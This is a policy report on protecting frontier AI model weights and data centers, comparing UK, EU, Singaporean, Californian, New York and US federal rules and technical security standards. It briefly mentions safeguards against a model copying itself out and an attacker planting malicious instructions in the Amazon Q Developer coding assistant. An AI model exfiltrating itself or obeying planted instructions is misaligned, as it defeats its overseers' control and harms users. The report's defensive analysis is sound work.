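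The most serious objection is that American AI depends on foreigners. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had gone to college in China and 37 percent in the United States. Normally only US citizens can get a security clearance. The rules allow a "limited access authorization" for some noncitizens, but it is meant for rare cases and doesn't cover top-secret information. If these jobs required a clearance, many researchers would have to leave, and some would take what they know to a foreign competitor.

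Supporters of vetting can point to Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing Google's AI trade secrets. According to the indictment, he was secretly working with Chinese companies, and a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office while he was in China. A duty to report foreign travel and outside work might have exposed him sooner, or at least given Google an early reason to dismiss him. It could apply to every employee with sensitive access, regardless of nationality. A citizenship test would also have excluded Ding, but it would have excluded many people who had stolen nothing, and it would have admitted Edward Snowden because he was a US citizen.

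A narrower rule would avoid much of the damage. Most researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to copy its weights, and RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes this restriction. The deepest checks could apply only to the few people who can export weights, change the software that guards them or approve someone else's request. This wouldn't protect research ideas, but those often spread anyway when people change jobs, and clearing every researcher to protect them would be a heavy burden.

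An investigation for a top-secret clearance can take many months even for a citizen, and an AI company may not want to leave an important job empty for that long. New employees could start on less sensitive work while they wait. The government could also offer quicker checks that don't lead to a clearance. Nuclear plants check workers before giving them unescorted access, and noncitizens can qualify. CISA's checks of workers at chemical facilities against the terrorist watchlist cost roughly $5 a name, though an AI developer would need checks designed to find spies.

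Universities could struggle to meet even modest requirements. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked the Defense Department for more flexible cybersecurity rules and more access to its compliance experts (Cummings 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). If outside academics needed a clearance to study frontier models, fewer of them would do it.

Clearances can also keep the public from learning about misconduct. People who hold them can go to prison for disclosing classified information, and they often have to submit their writing for government review. Snowden's leak revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress hadn't authorized the program. An AI researcher who found that a company was hiding a dangerous model might likewise have to stay silent or risk prosecution.

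Frontier companies already keep their best weights secret, so protecting them better wouldn't by itself stop anyone from publishing research on how the models behave. Congress could limit secrecy rules to weights and security details, and let employees take evidence of danger to a regulator without their employer's permission.

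## Laws that already reach data centers and AI developers

Several governments now have, or are close to having, laws that regulate either data centers or the companies that make AI models. A frontier developer can escape the defense rules by giving up its military contracts, but these laws would still apply to it or its data centers.

The United Kingdom designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first sector to receive that status since 2015.

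### From a British label to a British bill

The designation immediately gave operators a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies, and coordination with the emergency services after an incident, according to the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*. As in the United States, it imposed no duties. The law firm Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* notes that British data centers had never had to meet a minimum legal standard of cybersecurity or resilience.

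The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced on November 12, 2025, would create one. The case for it is mostly about outages. In July 2022, two data centers serving a hospital trust failed in a heatwave and took down most clinical computer systems at three hospitals. The government's policy paper on the bill, *Data centres*, estimates that outages cost the industry low single-digit billions of pounds a year. It also says that ten operators earn 80 percent of the industry's revenue, so a failure at one can affect many customers.

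The bill would cover any data center whose computing equipment has a rated power supply of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" site, which serves only its owner. Both thresholds are far below the 50 megawatts that NERC chose for its American grid standards, and any large training cluster would exceed them. But holding a copy of the weights takes much less power than a training run. A recent rack of 72 Nvidia chips has enough memory for a model of several terabytes and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so five such racks would stay under the 1-megawatt threshold.

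Kanishka Narayan, the minister handling the bill, defended using capacity as a proxy for how essential a site is. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), Narayan added that smaller sites could be partly covered if they supply an essential service. That would cover a small data center that a hospital depends on, but probably not one that only holds a valuable model, because the theft of a copy wouldn't interrupt an essential service.

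### What a British operator would have to do

Covered operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage security risks and limit the damage from incidents. This rule is performance-based and doesn't specify what kind of attacker operators must defend against. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would judge compliance with the help of a statutory code of practice. It could demand information, interview staff, enter sites, order interim security measures and impose daily fines. Sites run by the intelligence agencies or handling secret government data would be exempt.

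The duties would fall on whoever provides the data center service, which the policy paper defines as the building and its supporting systems, such as power, cooling and door controls. If an AI developer rented a hall in a 100-megawatt site, the landlord would have to keep hackers out of the cooling system. But the landlord might still have met every legal requirement if a thief copied the developer's model using a researcher's stolen password. The developer would have no duty as a tenant, although existing regulations separately cover companies that sell cloud computing. If the developer owned the site, its duties would depend largely on whether the code of practice treats the training software as part of the service.

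The reporting rules are more promising. An operator would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would then have to tell customers who had probably been harmed. Data centers would also have to report serious near misses. A developer could therefore learn of a break-in on its data center operator's network even if every server kept running, and could check its own systems before losing anything.

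The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The UK's Cyber Security & Resilience Bill at a glance* puts the maximum fine for serious breaches at £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 4 percent figure is higher for companies with turnover above £425 million, so it would set the limit for every large cloud company.

Singapore has moved faster, passing a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026 that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers to get a license, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The maximum fine is S$1 million or 10 percent of turnover in Singapore. A company that trains a model there and sells it elsewhere may have little local turnover, so 10 percent of it may be a small fine. Britain avoids this problem by using worldwide turnover.

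### Thirteen months in Parliament

The British bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but not yet law. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that the House of Commons finished its first examination on June 16 and that the House of Lords held its committee debates in September. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' response on December 7. Even after the bill passes, the data center duties will need further regulations to take effect, so more than two years after the designation, Britain cannot yet penalize data centers under the new regime.

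The bill also gained provisions about AI. In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. On October 19 the government proposed an amendment meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details would follow consultation with industry.

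Smith (2026), in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as giving officials wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that reading is right, the clause could matter more for model weights than all the data center provisions, because officials could inspect a model wherever its developer keeps it. They would still need a standard to inspect against. A British official would also struggle to enter a building in Texas without the company's consent, though a company that wants British customers has a reason to agree.

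Britain can also influence new sites through access to the grid, though it hasn't yet used this to improve security. The country has about 2 gigawatts of data center capacity and expects to need around 6 by 2030, and developers can wait years for a grid connection. In October 2026 the government offered quicker access to "strategic" data centers that meet voluntary tests. These include environmental standards and investment in local skills, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). The offer resembles IFP's proposal to trade faster American grid connections for better security, and the government could easily add a security test.

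### The European Union's rules for operators

The European Union's NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 17, 2024, lists data center services among its highly critical sectors. It generally covers companies with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets. Because these thresholds apply to the whole company and not to each building, an operator can't avoid the rules by splitting its servers among small sites.

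NIS2 also requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, but it adds a minimum list that includes incident handling, backups, supply-chain security, staff training, encryption where appropriate and multi-factor authentication. Operators must consider physical dangers such as fire and theft as well as hacking. Management must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. For the more important class of companies, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, and regulators can seek a temporary ban on a chief executive who ignores their orders.

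A separate 2024 EU regulation specifies which incidents data center operators must report. These include service that is limited for more than an hour, compromised physical access to the site, and incidents that could expose the operator's own trade secrets. The trade secrets category comes close to covering the theft of model weights, but only if the operator and the AI developer are the same company.

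Even then, the directive's preamble excludes in-house data centers that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that built a cluster in Europe solely to train its own models could argue that it provides no data center service. The British bill would cover the same site if it exceeded 10 megawatts. On this point the bill is better suited to frontier AI, where the most valuable facilities may have a single user.

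Early enforcement of NIS2 targeted governments. In May 2025, almost seven months after the deadline, the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully adopted the directive. An operator with sites in several countries could thus face binding rules in only some of them.

### The European Union's rules for developers

The EU's AI Act covers developers that offer their models in the EU, wherever they trained them. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The duty doesn't depend on the size of the data center or on whether the developer has a government contract.

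The Act doesn't define "adequate." Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do.

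That wording leaves the hardest decision, which attackers to plan for, to the developer. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final code doesn't use RAND's scale. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights should include that service in its security goal, and RAND's work suggests that every leading developer should expect this. But a company could defend a weaker goal by saying that it hadn't expected such an attacker. The NRC avoids this problem by describing the attacker for the companies it regulates.

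The code is more specific about the measures. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, which helps prevent copies from being forgotten. They encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, restrict physical access, and vet people who could reach them. They also guard against a model copying itself out, and they use outside reviewers and simulated attacks to check whether the defenses work. A developer can use different measures if they achieve the same objectives.

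If someone steals the weights, the code gives the developer five days to send a first report to the Commission's AI Office. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download. This exemption is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused, but it still has the duty in the Act and must show in some other way that its security is adequate. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover on August 2, 2026. That power was four months old in early December, and the AI Office will need staff who can tell a good security plan from one that only looks good, which DHS took years to find for chemical plants.

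### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or copying by outsiders or their own staff. They may redact details that would help an attacker.

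The law also requires the company to follow its framework and forbids materially misleading statements about its compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law protects employees who handle safety risks if they report certain dangers, so the state may hear of problems from inside the company.

SB 53 is weak on reporting theft. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model without hurting anyone would not meet this part of the definition. The most likely kind of serious theft may therefore go unreported, at least until someone uses the model to cause harm.

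New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, the act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but its deadline for reporting a safety incident is 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The department's years of enforcing cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers should help it do this.

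### Publishing a policy or reaching a standard

A duty to publish a security policy can discourage developers from making ambitious promises. Suppose one developer promises to stop amateur hackers and does so, while another promises to stop professional criminals, spends a hundred times as much, and misses one of its own deadlines. Under a law like SB 53, the second developer may have broken the law while the first has complied, so a cautious lawyer would advise both to promise less.

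Developers can also change their promises. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect, it narrowed the group of insiders those protections had to stop, excluding some employees with access to systems that process the weights. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticized the change. SB 53 would now require a company to publish and explain a material change like this within 30 days, but would not prevent it.

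There is still a good argument for publication. Legislators in 2025 didn't know enough to write a detailed standard for protecting weights, and a bad one could have required the wrong measures for years. Published frameworks let customers, researchers and other governments compare companies, and they make it harder for a company to abandon a commitment quietly. They also give regulators a draft to work from if they later set a minimum standard. But publication does little when a developer honestly discloses an inadequate policy.

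A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of California's approach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about the model's behavior, but commitments to protect model weights can be ambiguous too. If a framework promises "strong controls" on access, the attorney general first has to establish what the company meant.

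The British, EU and Singaporean laws set duties that a company can't rewrite, though words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" leave the level unclear until a regulator or court applies them. The laws also reach quite different harms:

| Law | Theft of weights | Sabotage | Outage | Grid disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill (not yet in force) | Mainly through the operator's own systems | Mainly through the operator's own systems | Yes | Perhaps an incident report |
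| NIS2 | Mainly through the operator's own systems | Mainly through the operator's own systems | Yes | No specific duty |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Partly, by restricting access to the model | Only as part of protecting the model's infrastructure | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, under the developer's own policy | Unauthorized changes to weights, under the developer's own policy | No | No |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, under the developer's own policy | Partly, under the developer's own policy | No | No |

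The penalties differ just as much. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to about $600 million under the AI Act. If it also ran a covered data center in Britain, the bill would allow a fine of up to $800 million for a serious breach there. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005 percent of the same revenue. A company might spend more than that on legal work for its framework, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

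### Voluntary cooperation in Washington

The federal government has not imposed a comparable duty. Under a mid-2026 executive order, developers of "covered frontier models" can choose whether to cooperate with the government, and those that agree can later stop cooperating. The order therefore creates no enforceable duty to prevent theft, sabotage, an outage or a grid disturbance.

Voluntary cooperation can still improve security when developers and the government each want something from it. Developers can't easily find out which foreign intelligence services are targeting them, but national security agencies may be able to tell them. A company that fears losing its most valuable asset has good reason to accept that help. But a company that would rather spend its time and money on its next model can refuse, while its competitors spend theirs on better security.

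A president can't turn such an order into a general security mandate without Congress. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law such as California's SB 53. Only Congress could override SB 53 directly. If it did so without setting its own standard, it would remove one of the few American laws that make developers keep their promises about protecting model weights.

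## The American dispute over designating AI as critical infrastructure

Much of the American debate in 2026 was about whether to add AI or data centers to the government's list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Designation mainly brings federal help and attention. It is a smaller step than giving a federal agency the power to set security rules for AI developers, which Congress could also do. But the people arguing over designation also disagree about questions that would matter for a binding law, such as what harm the government should try to prevent and whether it can help a company resist a foreign state.

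### A seventeenth sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published the most detailed proposal, *The Invisible Backbone*, in August 2026. ARI wants the president to designate an AI sector with four parts. The "brains" are the models, including their weights and the software for training and testing them. The "brawn" is the data centers and their hardware. The "building blocks" are chip design, chip factories and their supply chain. "Benefit delivery" covers the platforms that serve finished models to customers. The sector would also include on-site power plants and the fiber that connects AI data centers.

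ARI measures this sector against criteria that CISA proposed in 2021. The criteria are whether the sector's parts provide common functions, whether losing them would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave the risks poorly managed, and whether the sector would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

ARI argues that losing AI would be debilitating, first because so many people depend on it. It cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and it describes AI in military targeting, bank fraud detection and grid maintenance. The survey shows that many federal employees use AI, but not that they depend on it. An employee who drafts memos with a chatbot can manage without it for a week. Fraud detection would be harder to replace, but ARI doesn't estimate how much damage an outage would do.

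ARI's argument from concentration is better. A few companies build the models that many other products run on, so a flaw in one model can cause problems in all of those products at once. In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. The attacker tampered with the software around the model, as could happen with any popular program, but a compromised model could do similar damage and be harder to detect.

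The government turned down a similar request for space systems in 2024. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate sector didn't make sense. ARI replies that space already had regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, while no agency has comparable authority over AI. That difference is real, but it doesn't address the reason officials gave, which applies to AI at least as well. ARI's evidence that every sector uses AI also supports the argument that each sector's existing agency should deal with it.

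Under ARI's plan, a lead agency would identify the AI companies whose failure would do the most damage and work with industry on security standards. Intelligence agencies would assess the threats and share what the law allowed. ARI says designation would also bring the sector under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. That would oblige companies to report incidents, but the requirement depends on rules that DHS proposed in 2024, and CISA was still planning public meetings about them in April 2026. ARI also wants Congress to go beyond designation by having CISA audit AI data centers and develop enforceable standards with the companies.

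ARI favors CISA as the lead agency. Jessica Maksimov, one of the report's authors, told CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense because of its legal mission, its experience with eight other sectors and its work on problems that cross industries.

### The April hearing on data centers

Four months earlier, a House subcommittee had considered the narrower idea of creating a separate sector for data centers. Iranian drones had hit Amazon facilities the month before. At the April 29 hearing, the chair, Tennessee Republican Andy Ogles, complained that no agency was clearly responsible for leading the response to such an attack, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*.

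Three of the four witnesses were sympathetic. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade group for broadband companies, saw a benefit in giving data centers their own coordinating council, a forum where companies in a sector work with the government. Visner (2026), who chairs the board of a group that shares information about threats to space systems, submitted testimony almost entirely about space, but told the panel it was "absolutely necessary" to protect data centers as critical infrastructure.

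Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, went furthest. He suggested a single sector for data centers and cloud providers, since many of the same companies own both. According to Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter that summarizes hearings, he also thought new data centers should meet baseline standards, including a safe distance from possible attackers, protection against drones, and rules for cybersecurity and suppliers. In his written testimony, he had asked only that Congress make CISA explain where data centers and cloud services fit in the existing sectors.

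News reports differ on the position of the fourth witness, Scott Algeier, who runs the Information Technology-Information Sharing and Analysis Center (IT-ISAC), through which technology companies warn each other about threats. MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label* reported that all four witnesses supported copying Britain's separate designation, while CyberScoop reported that Algeier took no position. Both quote him saying that data centers are already part of critical infrastructure discussions, which sounds more like a defense of the existing arrangement than a request for a new sector.

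That arrangement has practical advantages. The IT-ISAC's members already include AI companies, cloud providers and data centers, and it has a special group for data center operators. An intruder at a large cloud company might move from its office software to its servers and then to its AI models. The company's security team would have to deal with the whole intrusion, and would probably prefer to call one federal agency instead of two or three.

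But the existing arrangement was not working well in April. CISA had wanted to meet Algeier's data center group to learn what the facilities depend on. The meetings didn't happen because the government shutdown had furloughed the CISA staff doing that work.

### Adding companies one at a time

Since July 2026, DHS has been able to bring in AI companies through its ANCHOR-CI program without creating a sector for them. The program, named for an "Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience," replaced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which had given companies legal protection when they discussed sensitive weaknesses with officials. DHS disbanded CIPAC in March 2025, and Algeier testified that most of the industry's work with CISA then stopped.

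ANCHOR-CI lets CISA quickly call a meeting about a new threat, and CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors. While CISA was developing the program, its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the program would allow working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Andersen also wanted better contact with companies that had no clear place in the old framework. CISA could therefore add Anthropic and OpenAI to the IT sector and start a working group on the theft of model weights, without first deciding whether chip factories belong in an AI sector.

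The program fits CISA's changing approach to critical infrastructure. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reported that the agency was moving from broad sectors toward the "crown jewels," the particular systems whose disruption would do the most harm. A short list of such systems could include the largest AI facilities without covering thousands of ordinary server rooms.

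### Doubts from two former officials

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, in either a new sector or an existing one. But he told CyberScoop that agencies would fight over which should lead. The Commerce and Treasury departments have had larger roles in the Trump administration's AI policy, and Hayden said everyone in the government has to agree on the lead agency. The campaign to make space a critical infrastructure sector ran into the same problem.

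Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects the government to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data center operators. He worries that telling a new sector to work like the others means little when the existing 16 are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning." For example, the nuclear sector still has binding security rules, while the chemical sector's program lapsed in 2023. He also said it was too early to know whether ANCHOR-CI would be better than what it replaced.

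McKay (2026) reported in November, in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, that CISA, ARI's preferred agency, had lost about a third of its workforce under Trump. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) reports that CISA never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and didn't get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview when other agencies did.

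Jacob Krell, of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs, told ClearanceJobs that if agencies like CISA shrink while data centers become more important, "policymakers trade substance for ceremony." ARI does want the government to build up its capacity, but hiring the right people would take time, as it did for the chemical security program.

### What Senator Warner would make mandatory

On July 21, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced a package of AI bills. According to summaries in his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), the mandatory duties for data centers concern energy and water. Operators would have to report to the state how much of each they use, and companies planning new sites would have to file estimates at least 180 days before opening. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency could fine companies that failed to report or lied.

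The same bill would let an AI data center claim "bonus depreciation" only if it had a Gold or Platinum rating from LEED, a green-building program. This tax break lets a company deduct much of the cost of new equipment immediately instead of over many years. A second bill would take the tax break away from AI data centers for five years and spend the added revenue on helping workers. A facility could comply with both bills even if it protected its model weights poorly.

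Another bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require NSA-led tests of frontier models before release. For the companies' own security, its summary describes only recommendations. An advisory committee would recommend best practices for controlling access to models and laboratories, and CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write others for the AI supply chain. The government could therefore learn how dangerous a model was while leaving its developer to decide how well to guard it. A thief might also copy the weights months before the test.

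Warner introduced a bill in June that would make CISA update its cybersecurity plans for the existing 16 sectors, according to Nextgov's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026). Some updating is overdue, since the latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015, according to Montgomery's testimony.

Congress or a regulator could also require security without deciding whether AI is a sector, as IFP's plan for data centers on the grid would do. Congress could secure model weights the same way, by regulating anyone who holds a sufficiently capable model, without settling where the AI sector ends. A law would also be more durable than a presidential memorandum, which the next president can replace.

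Such a law would be difficult to pass. Montgomery told the House that unrelated partisan fights had blocked important cybersecurity bills even after the responsible committee had advanced them.

### The White House's cooperative approach

The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. An executive order on June 2 created a central channel for infrastructure operators, AI companies and the government to fix software flaws before attackers used them, S&P Global reported. In July, the White House announced a group that would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security has also been planning a center where AI companies can share information about threats.

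In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described plans to use AI to defend critical infrastructure and urged chief executives to monitor AI agents in it (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). These efforts focus mostly on using AI to protect hospitals, banks and utilities, or on protecting them from AI, and less on protecting AI companies' own facilities.

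CISA has had no visible part in the White House's new AI task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that experts thought the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. The administration doesn't seem attached to formal roles. In March, Andersen, a CISA official, said that relationships should determine which agency takes the lead with a sector, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*.

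Algeier made a good case to Congress for voluntary sharing. Companies tell the government about attacks partly because the law protects them from liability and exempts the information from public records requests. A company that expects an investigation may call its lawyers first and share less. The IT-ISAC takes no government money, yet it tracked 6,351 ransomware incidents in 2025, including 746 in the IT sector. Developers also have a commercial reason to protect their models, as ARI acknowledges.

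A weakness of this approach is that voluntary cooperation can stop when either side loses interest. In 2025 the government ended CIPAC, withdrawing the legal protection companies had relied on, and companies across several sectors canceled meetings.

### Cost, competition and subsidies

In written testimony on supply chains for communications equipment, Mayer, who supported a coordinating council for data centers, warned Congress that several agencies apply different standards to the same companies. Mayer said this raised costs and could slow the deployment of secure technology, and asked Congress to align existing powers before adding requirements. A frontier developer could have the same trouble if CISA, FERC and two states each required a different security plan. Algeier made a related complaint that the proposed incident-reporting rules would send CISA more reports than it could process.

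Neither complaint is a strong reason to oppose designation alone, because designation adds few duties. Both are stronger objections to the enforceable standards that ARI hopes will follow.

Other critics worry that regulation protects large companies from competition. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in startups, argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that big AI companies stood to profit from rules that kept out startups and open-source rivals. He was writing about AI regulation in general, but the concern is reasonable here too, because a large developer can afford to send staff to every meeting where companies and officials discuss standards, while a startup with 20 employees can't. A duty that applied only to the most capable models would spare most startups, but the large developers could still shape it to suit themselves.

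Designation would also give federal services, often for free, to some of the world's richest companies. Warner's framework objects to federal tax policies that subsidize data centers while communities and taxpayers bear the costs, and the same objection could apply to free security. Supporters could answer that the help also protects the hospitals and banks that use these companies' services. That is convincing for threat warnings, which cost little to send to one more company, but less so for incident response, because a team that CISA sends to a frontier developer can't help a small water utility that day.

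### Where the sides part

Ogles and Montgomery were mostly worried about outages. Montgomery's main example was a failure at Amazon's cloud division in October 2025, when a simple configuration mistake disrupted Venmo, Snapchat, Delta Air Lines and many others. The outage lasted less than a day but may have cost the global economy billions of dollars. A critical infrastructure sector for data centers and cloud providers makes sense for this problem, because many industries need to plan for the same failure. It makes less sense for a training cluster, since a hospital won't lose service when a training run stops.

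For people more worried about theft, ARI's definition fits better than a data center sector because it includes a model's weights wherever a developer keeps them. Customers may notice nothing when someone copies the weights, so there may be no emergency response for a lead agency to coordinate. Even under ARI's definition, Congress would have to go beyond designation before a company had to protect the weights.

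A second disagreement is about whether developers already have enough reason to spend on security. Suppose a measure costs $150 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the measure is worth only $100 million a year to the company, so it would be sensible for the company not to buy it. If the theft would also cost the rest of the country $8 billion, the measure is worth $500 million a year overall. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if a hostile state got a model that could attack power grids, much of the damage would probably fall on people other than the developer.

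ARI also believes the government can help companies defend against foreign states in ways they can't manage alone. RAND's view of SL5 supports this, but the record of the communications sector is discouraging. Phone companies have belonged to a designated sector for more than 20 years, yet the Chinese hacking campaign Salt Typhoon breached at least nine American telecommunications and internet companies. In 2021, GAO told CISA to assess whether its help for the sector was working. According to Montgomery, CISA still hadn't done so by April 2026.

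## Which features would work for training clusters and model weights

Nobody wrote the existing American security regimes with training clusters in mind, but an AI regulator could still borrow parts of them.

| | Electric grid | Nuclear power plants | Chemical facilities | Defense contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies on the high-voltage grid, with most duties for high- and medium-impact systems | Every licensed plant | About 3,200 high-risk sites in 2023 | Companies that hold sensitive government information |
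| Assumed attacker | None specified | A trained armed team, an insider, bombs and a cyberattack, but not a foreign military | Terrorists | Spies and hackers, including state hackers at the strictest level |
| Checks | Audits, mostly of records | Inspections, with a mock attack every three years | Approval of each site's plan, then inspections | Government reviews of cleared facilities; mostly self-assessment elsewhere |
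| Penalties | Up to $1,584,648 per violation per day | Fines or shutdown | Fines or shutdown | Loss of contracts or clearance; fraud cases |
| Cost | $52.8 million a year in paperwork for the whole industry | About $4.4 million a year per plant in wages for directly employed guards, about a decade ago | About $800,000 per plant, by an early forecast | $21.1 million for a larger company to add the strictest measures |
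| Main failure | Most equipment gets the lighter rules | Guards slept at Peach Bottom, and inspectors missed it | Five years without an approved plan, then a lapse in 2023 | Companies overstated their own security |

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares these regimes with the rules for health records, payment cards and government cloud services. It could not establish which approach protects best, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. A regulator therefore has to judge each feature mostly by how well it fits AI.

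### Where ordinary security standards fall short

The technical standards behind these regimes are also an imperfect fit. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reviews the most widely used ones and finds that they were not written with AI training in mind, though many of their measures still apply. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes many of the same problems.

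On an office network, firewalls usually inspect data as it enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most of the traffic flows between the chips, and there is far too much of it for the usual tools to inspect. It makes more sense to monitor the data leaving the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson note that high-security sites can limit how fast data leaves.

Limiting outbound data is harder when several campuses train one model together, as Microsoft's do over dedicated fiber. The chips have to send updates between campuses at full speed, so a strict limit on data leaving each campus would stop the training. The operator would need to limit data leaving the whole group of sites and protect the lines between them.

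Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff remotely monitor the server, restart it and update its firmware, the low-level software that starts before the operating system. An intruder who reached the network connecting these controllers could plant malicious firmware across the cluster, and it could survive even if the operator wiped every disk. The intruder could also switch thousands of servers off and on, which might disturb the power grid.

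The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating this management network as the most sensitive one in the building. Operators would isolate it, tightly restrict access and vet their firmware suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware "root of trust," a component that checks firmware before the server runs it. They also point to confidential computing, which protects data from the operator's own staff while the chips process it.

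Vetting a supplier helps only if the buyer can choose a different one. Few companies make the specialized chips and network equipment, so data center operators have little bargaining power. A rule that applied only to AI developers would make them responsible for firmware they can't change, so Congress should consider putting some duties on the suppliers. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, also urges governments to identify key components that come from China and move production of them to more trusted places.

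Developers need checkpoints to resume training after hardware failures, but thieves can use them too. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, and a single failure can halt a run. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends strict access controls on checkpoint storage and measures to detect tampering. To speed up recovery, Guo and Tomlinson recommend software that recomputes only the work a failed chip lost. This software might also let developers keep fewer checkpoints.

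Stopping an intruder can be expensive too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, or $23 million a day, so a security team that sees a suspicious alert will hesitate to pause the whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation wants developers to prepare response plans for stolen weights and poisoned checkpoints. A rule could require those plans to name someone with the authority to stop a run.

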